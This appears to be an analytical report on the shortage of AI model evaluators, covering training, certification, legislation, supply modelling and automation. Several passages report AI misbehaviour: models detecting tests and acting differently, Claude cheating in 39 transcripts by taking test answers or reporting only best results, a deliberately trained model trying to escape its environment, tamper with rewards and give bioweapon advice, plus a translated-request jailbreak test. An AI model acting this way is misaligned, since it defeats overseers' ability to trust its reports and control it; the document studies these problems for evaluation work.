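The consultants who passed could probably learn to build and run capability tests fairly quickly. They had three days to understand unfamiliar code, add a new method and report what they did, and the engineering side of evaluation is similar work. ARENA's participants learned the basic tools in a week, and an experienced engineer might need only a little longer to use them well.

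Teaching them to decide what to test would take longer. Even the strongest firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior safety researcher, to set the goals and direct the research. That arrangement works when a client knows what it wants, but an evaluator often has to notice that the client has asked the wrong question, or that a good score came from a broken test. The trial didn't measure either skill.

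Retrained consultants would be most useful at first in a team that already has experienced evaluators. A developer could start them on test environments and repeat runs, then let them draw conclusions as they pass the kind of sign-off a converted rater would need. Allowing weeks for the initial work and several months for learning to draw conclusions seems reasonable, but nobody has tested this.

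Availability is also a problem. The 1,121 people already have jobs. Smaller firms in the trial often said they were short of capacity, while larger ones wanted a minimum contract size. A firm that advises a developer on other projects may also be reluctant to give that developer bad news.

### Is there a qualification for AI evaluators?

A recognised qualification would make hiring easier for employers that can't judge a consultant's or an epidemiologist's background. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that there were not yet any criteria for certifying AI evaluators or institutions to certify them. They work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the profession's growth, but their claim is easy to check against the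 certificates on offer.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold an audit qualification and pass an exam on AI governance, operations and auditing methods. Training companies also run courses of about five days on auditing organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These certificates show that someone can check whether a company has suitable rules and follows them, but earning one doesn't require getting the best performance from a model, reading transcripts or finding a fault in a test environment.

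The UK government has plans that could go further. In September 2025, its technology department published a roadmap for independent AI assurance, which includes auditing and testing. The department proposed that a group of organisations write a code of ethics and a skills framework, with certification or registration of individuals as a possible later step. The government has since scrapped the department, and the plan doesn't appear to have produced a certificate so far. Kalkar and colleagues are therefore right about evaluators, though their claim would be too strong if it covered every kind of AI auditor.

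In 2024, the UK government estimated that more than 12,000 people worked in AI assurance in Britain, including many in consulting and compliance. Far fewer people test advanced models. The number of experienced evaluators outside the developers is probably in the hundreds, judging by the size of METR and the UK institute and by how few such organisations exist. An exact figure would require agreement on what qualifies someone as an evaluator.

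Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying evaluators based on their observed performance. Evaluators would take proficiency tests like those used for forensic laboratory staff, with some test cases hidden in their ordinary work. They would renew the certificate periodically and could specialise by sector or region. An organisation would need certified staff to get official approval, and that approval would cover only particular kinds of evaluation.

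Hidden test cases are the best part of this proposal. An exam can show that a candidate knows why a failed test may be misleading, but a transcript with a planted fault would show whether she notices one when she is busy. Experienced evaluators disagree with each other, so agreeing on the right answers would be difficult. A certificate could also go out of date quickly. Privacy professionals renew one of their main certificates every two years, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

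Certification could also make the field less varied. Kalkar and colleagues note that current evaluators often share social circles and ways of thinking with developers' employees. Fellowships may add to this overlap, because many of their mentors work for developers. If people from these circles write the exam, it could favor candidates who think like them and exclude experienced outsiders, whom the field already struggles to judge.

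### How long established inspectorates take

Bank supervision is one field with a mature training system. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, hires many graduates as assistant examiners. They take classes and work on real examinations under experienced colleagues. After about four or five years, they take a test of whether they can lead the examination of a small community bank. Those who pass become commissioned national bank examiners.

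Other inspectorates train people somewhat faster. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller American banks, usually need about four years to train, and those at the Federal Reserve need about three. Britain's Health and Safety Executive trains new workplace inspectors for around two years.

An AI evaluator may not need to train for as long as a bank examiner. Someone with a doctorate or ten years in computer security has already learned much of what a young bank examiner has to learn at work. Evaluators also don't usually have to master a large body of law or be able to defend an enforcement order. And a five-year course would have trouble staying current. One that started in November 2021 would have begun a year before ChatGPT was released.

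Still, unlike the fellowships, the examiners' training lasts long enough for a trainee to work on many examinations and see which of her early judgements were wrong, and it begins with simple cases. A newly commissioned examiner leads the review of a small bank long before she leads the review of a large one. Evaluators could likewise start with older or less capable models.

Some laws already depend on qualified people being available. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual audits by qualified outside professionals starting in 2028, and that California will require AI auditors to register by 2029. If a graduate started training today and it took as long as a national bank examiner's training, they would finish in 2030 or 2031.

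## Can training keep pace with demand?

METR finds it easier to raise money than to hire evaluators. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, sees talent as the main limit, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview with Business Insider that summer. She said she would ideally make the team many times larger and could already raise the money for it. METR had about 35 employees at the time.

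Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $71 million would pay for METR's 35 people for more than four years. METR may cost more per person, but the estimate fits Barnes's claim that money isn't the main limit.

METR's pay is high for a nonprofit. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of a METR job advert, gives a pay range of $285,548 to $503,116. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. But METR, like the UK institute, has no shares to offer.

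The team has still grown. It had about 20 people in late 2024, when it was looking for its first dedicated recruiter, according to METR's *Technical Recruiter*. The Indian Express' April 2026 profile, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, puts it at 30. By July 2026 it had 35, which is growth of about 40% a year since late 2024.

Barnes is describing a shortage of people who meet METR's standards at the pay METR offers. Candidates may face a coding test, take-home tasks, several interviews and a two-day in-person trial, and METR could fill its posts faster if it asked for less. Other evaluators have grown more quickly. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. Vals AI can probably recruit from a wider pool, because judging whether a model handles legal work well doesn't require knowing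 how a model might hide its abilities.

METR is short of people to carry out evaluations as well as senior theorists. When it merged its research vacancies into one advert, it was mainly hiring for its evaluations team. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. He would like the whole field to be ten times larger.

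### Limits that hiring would not remove

Testers also complain about time, access and cost. In late July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting days with a model before its release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can use it. They soon reach that cap, and adding staff would not raise it.

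Larger tests also use more computing, and some require expensive materials. A client asked EquiStamp, which Chris Canal runs, to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using serious software flaws that nobody has published. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal says he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, but open internet access let models reach real systems in several of the year's incidents.

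Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Testers who rely on voluntary access can't insist on more time.

Barnes and Chan could both be right, because a tester needs people as well as access. METR has better access than most, so it probably runs out of people first. A smaller tester with four days and a shared connection may run out of access while its staff still have time.

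Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training because a misaligned model could already do harm at that stage. Testing during training would also spread the work over the year instead of concentrating it in the days before a launch, and this steadier schedule would suit a permanent team better than a vendor. But pre-release tests would still be needed, so the total work would probably increase.

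### What is adding to demand?

Companies and legislators have both promised more outside evaluation since the summer of 2026. The table gives the position in November.

| Source of demand | Status | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged them in September and have since made agreements | Teams inside the companies for weeks or months |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company that takes part |
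| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in July; audits start in 2028 | Annual audits of the largest developers |
| California SB 813 | Governor Newsom signed it in September | A framework for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Newsom signed it in September; auditors must register by 2029 | A state register of AI auditors |
| Massachusetts' Mass Wins Act | Legislators are still negotiating the final text | Annual audits, plus risk evaluations about every four months |
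| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Introduced in July; unlikely to pass this Congress | Audits of how the largest developers manage risk |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks an AI company's safety on the public's behalf, much as an accounting firm checks a company's books. Irwin (2026) argues in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that the main obstacle to a demanding verification system is a shortage of people with the right skills. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas, told her that very few people can answer the technical questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but didn't think the problem was insurmountable.

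The audits in these laws and bills require different kinds of expertise. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company has kept its own promises. Someone with ordinary audit training could do much of this, such as confirming that the company ran the tests it said it would. The Massachusetts bill would also have outsiders assess a model's catastrophic risks, and the FRONTIER Act would have auditors decide whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. Both tasks need experienced evaluators. The California laws, as CNBC describes them, do more to organise the market for auditors than to create work for them. So the heaviest demand for evaluators would come from bills that haven't passed.

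By a rough calculation, the Massachusetts bill could require about 14 full-time people. This assumes that it covers six developers, that each needs three evaluations a year, and that each evaluation takes six people six weeks, for a total of 648 person-weeks a year. But if all six developers needed an evaluation in the same month, the work would take 36 people, one more than METR employed in July.

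Legislation could also increase supply. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that with clear rules, more employees of AI companies might be willing to join METR, and that the field could expand very quickly. The Massachusetts bill would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies, which would ease the problem Chan describes. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while private organisations build up their staff.

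Faster releases increase demand for evaluation even without new laws. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and each needed its own tests. The tests are also getting longer. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and the length of task the best models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If a task takes an expert three weeks, METR has to pay for that time or rely on an estimate.

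But demand doesn't have to rise with every release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and how those companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model at its public release. A company could then release five models between assessments without needing a separate report for each, although someone would still have to check whether any of them was unusually dangerous.

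### An invented example of supply and demand

This invented example shows how training affects the supply of evaluators. A field starts with 100 evaluators, and each takes on one trainee a year. Half the trainees qualify after a year, and 15% of the evaluators leave. For every 100 evaluators, 50 people therefore join and 15 go, so supply grows by 35% a year:

100 × (1 + 0.50 − 0.15)³ ≈ 246 evaluators after three years

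In the example, there is initially enough work for 100 evaluators, and the amount doubles every year. Teaching a trainee and checking their work takes a fifth of a supervisor's time, and trainees' work isn't counted until they qualify.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, with training | 100 | 135 | 182 | 246 |
| Testing capacity, with training | 80 | 108 | 146 | 197 |
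| Testing capacity, with no training | 100 | 85 | 72 | 61 |
| Demand | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

Training initially reduces the field's testing capacity from 100 to 80, and capacity takes most of a year to recover. A developer with a release due in six months may be tempted to delay training, but over any longer period that would be a mistake, because without new people the field would shrink to 61 evaluators. Each employer also risks losing newly qualified trainees to competitors, so each has a reason to leave training to others.

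Even with steady training, the field ends up with less than a third of the evaluators it needs. This estimate excludes the time evaluators spend on supervision. The next table shows how the shortfall varies when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Evaluators after 3 years | Demand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 800 | 554 |
| Nobody leaves | 338 | 800 | 462 |
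| Three-quarters of trainees qualify | 410 | 800 | 390 |
| All trainees qualify | 633 | 800 | 167 |
| Training takes two years | 104 | 800 | 696 |
| Demand grows by 50% a year | 246 | 338 | 92 |

The growth of demand matters most. Slowing it from 100% to 50% a year narrows the gap more than getting every trainee to qualify. Nobody has measured how fast demand for evaluators is growing, and the rate could be well below 100%. Regular company-wide assessments and slower releases would both hold it down. Business Insider's report on METR raised the possibility that AI companies would have to release new models less often if there weren't enough people to assess them.

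Training time has a large effect on the supply of evaluators. If training takes two years and each evaluator can supervise only one person at a time, nobody qualifies until the end of the second year, and the field has barely grown by the end of the third. Improving retention would help less than shortening training, because only 15% of evaluators leave.

To match demand that doubles each year, every evaluator would need to supervise 2.3 trainees at a time. Each trainee takes a fifth of a supervisor's time, so supervision would take up 46% of every evaluator's working week and initially leave the field with 54% of its full testing capacity. Adding trainees therefore can't solve the problem unless each one needs less supervision.

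The invented growth rate of 35% is close to METR's actual rate of 40%. But METR can hire people who trained elsewhere, so some of its growth comes from taking staff from other employers, and its rate may overstate how fast the whole field can expand.

### What would converting contractors change?

Experienced contractors need less supervision than beginners. Suppose the invented field also converts 30 contractors at the start, and each is ready after three months of supervision. Supervising them would take 1.5 years of evaluators' time in total. Supervising 30 beginners would take six years, and only 15 would qualify. Beginners would therefore need eight times as much supervision per qualified evaluator as experienced contractors.

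The 30 contractors can then train others, so after three years the field has about 320 evaluators instead of 246. This is a useful gain, but conversion on this scale happens only once, while demand keeps doubling. A 30% larger workforce can absorb about four and a half months of that growth.

The calculation also assumes that the contractors weren't already testing models full-time. If they were, hiring them only moves them from the vendor to the developer, and the number of people doing the work stays the same. Conversion would add the most when a contractor has spare hours, as with a physician who writes test cases one day a week or a red-teamer whose project has ended. Raters usually have spare hours too, but without evaluation experience they would count as ordinary trainees.

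Between March and June 2026, METR "converted some of our strongest infrastructure contractors to full-time roles" and hired from leading doctoral programmes. This is the closest documented case to the conversion of a contracted evaluator, although METR is a nonprofit rather than a developer, and people who build its infrastructure don't necessarily interpret results. METR doesn't say how many contractors it converted or what training they received. The case also suggests a practical advantage of conversion, since an employer that has watched someone build its systems for months doesn't need a two-day trial to judge their ability.

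### How much can automation do?

In the invented example, 246 evaluators would each have to do more than three times as much work to meet demand, or about four times as much if they kept training others. An evaluator who hands half her work to a machine can at most double her output. To quadruple it, she would have to hand over three-quarters of her work and spend no time checking what the machine did.

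Software already does part of evaluators' work. Petri is a free set of alignment tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025. An "auditor" model puts the tested model through simulated situations, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models will sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will trust its results as neutral.

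Petri lets one evaluator cover far more situations than she could write and review herself. But a model can often detect a test, and may then behave differently. Dish, an addition to Petri, makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and software the model would have in real use. Someone still has to judge whether the model detected the test, which is much harder than counting bad answers.

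Anthropic has also had Claude do some of the work of alignment researchers. Claude's task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model and tested the result, then repeated the process. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score on a set of tests and a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. Its methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

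Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise their own methods. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favors Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. Anthropic sees the result more as evidence that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine than as a contest.

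Claude's task here was to fix models rather than find out what was wrong with them. It could improve a score because people had already chosen the problem and built the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for any test to exist. The experiment also created more work for evaluators. A monitoring model read about 1,600 transcripts and found 39 in which Claude had tried to cheat, for example by taking the answers to a test or reporting only its best results. That count excludes any attempts the monitor missed.

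Designing a test has proved much harder to automate. For METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America is relaying MIT Technology Review's coverage and doesn't give the number of designs, so it is hard to know how close any of them came to being useful. But the result matches METR's May risk report, in which AI agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, and were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement.

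Automated red-teaming has a related weakness. In several studies, automated attackers found more ways to make a model misbehave than human testers did, and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts these results but argues that the attackers search only a list of harms that people chose beforehand, so searching faster doesn't reveal harms missing from the list. He compares this with cryptographers who spent years proving that bank security was mathematically sound while thieves exploited badly installed machines and careless staff.

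Gaikwad tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 75 harmful requests. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but when the requests were translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. The experiment has obvious weaknesses. One machine translated the requests and another judged the answers, and no native speaker checked either. The same 75 requests were used in all five languages, so the 375 tests weren't independent, and the statistical result looks stronger than it is.

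The test supports only part of Gaikwad's argument. It shows that tests in English can miss failures in other languages, but it didn't uncover a new kind of harm, because every request came from an existing list. Once Gaikwad had thought of adding languages, software did the rest in about two hours on one computer. That suggests dividing the work so that people decide what a test has left out and software searches the larger list. It also gives employers a reason to hire evaluators with different backgrounds, since they are more likely to notice what is missing.

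### When machines flag more than people can check

Automation can also create work for the people it was meant to help. During training, a model practises tasks in thousands of small computer set-ups, called training environments, that reward it for success. If an environment is flawed, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic built tools to review these environments automatically, but a person still had to decide whether the problem in each flagged environment was real. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than it could filter them out or fix them.

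In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Teams tested and repaired what they had built, and the company rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included rewards for cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. Each one needed a new approval before Anthropic could use it again.

Suppose a company creates 5,000 environments a month and its software flags 10% of them. If a person needs an hour to judge each flag, the reviews take 500 hours a month, or about three people working full time. If the company doubles its output, it needs about six people, unless the software gets better at telling real flaws from false alarms. Faster software wouldn't reduce this work, and more sensitive software would add to it by flagging more environments.

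People under this kind of pressure also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. A sample of dismissed flags would also make good training material for new evaluators, because a senior colleague could check whether they spot the real ones.

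An Anthropic experiment shows why these mistakes matter. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on biological weapons to score well with an automated grader. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Because the model was trained on a concentrated set of flawed environments, the experiment can't show how much harm a few missed flags would do, but it does show that checking flags is safety work, even if the task looks routine.

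### Borrowing engineers from other teams

A developer that needs people quickly can draw on the thousands it already employs. For its spring security drive, Anthropic borrowed about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a while to help, and product teams paused most new features.

The 150 engineers outnumbered METR's staff by more than four to one. Anthropic didn't have to recruit them or negotiate with a vendor, and they already knew some of its systems. No training programme could have produced so many people in a few weeks. But using them meant pausing product development, which a company under commercial pressure may not be willing to do often.

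But the engineers were improving the company's security, not testing its models. Having plenty of them didn't help, because nobody had directed them to evaluations, where the weak point was. An experienced evaluator would have been more likely to ask what the models could reach from a partner's machines.

Engineers on loan would be most useful for building and checking test environments. After the July incidents, Anthropic added software that detects escape attempts and blocks them as they happen, and moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to better-isolated machines. A good product engineer could help with both almost immediately. Learning to interpret results takes longer than a two- or three-month loan. If Anthropic had tried to teach all 150 engineers, each taking a fifth of a supervisor's time, it would have needed the equivalent of 30 full-time evaluators for the teaching alone.

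Engineers on loan also have a conflict of interest, because they will soon return to teams that want to release their products. They can fix a broken test with little risk of bias, but a permanent evaluator should decide whether the model has passed it. Some of the engineers may find they like the work and are good at it. A developer could offer them permanent evaluation posts when their loans end, then train them alongside any contractors it converts to employees.
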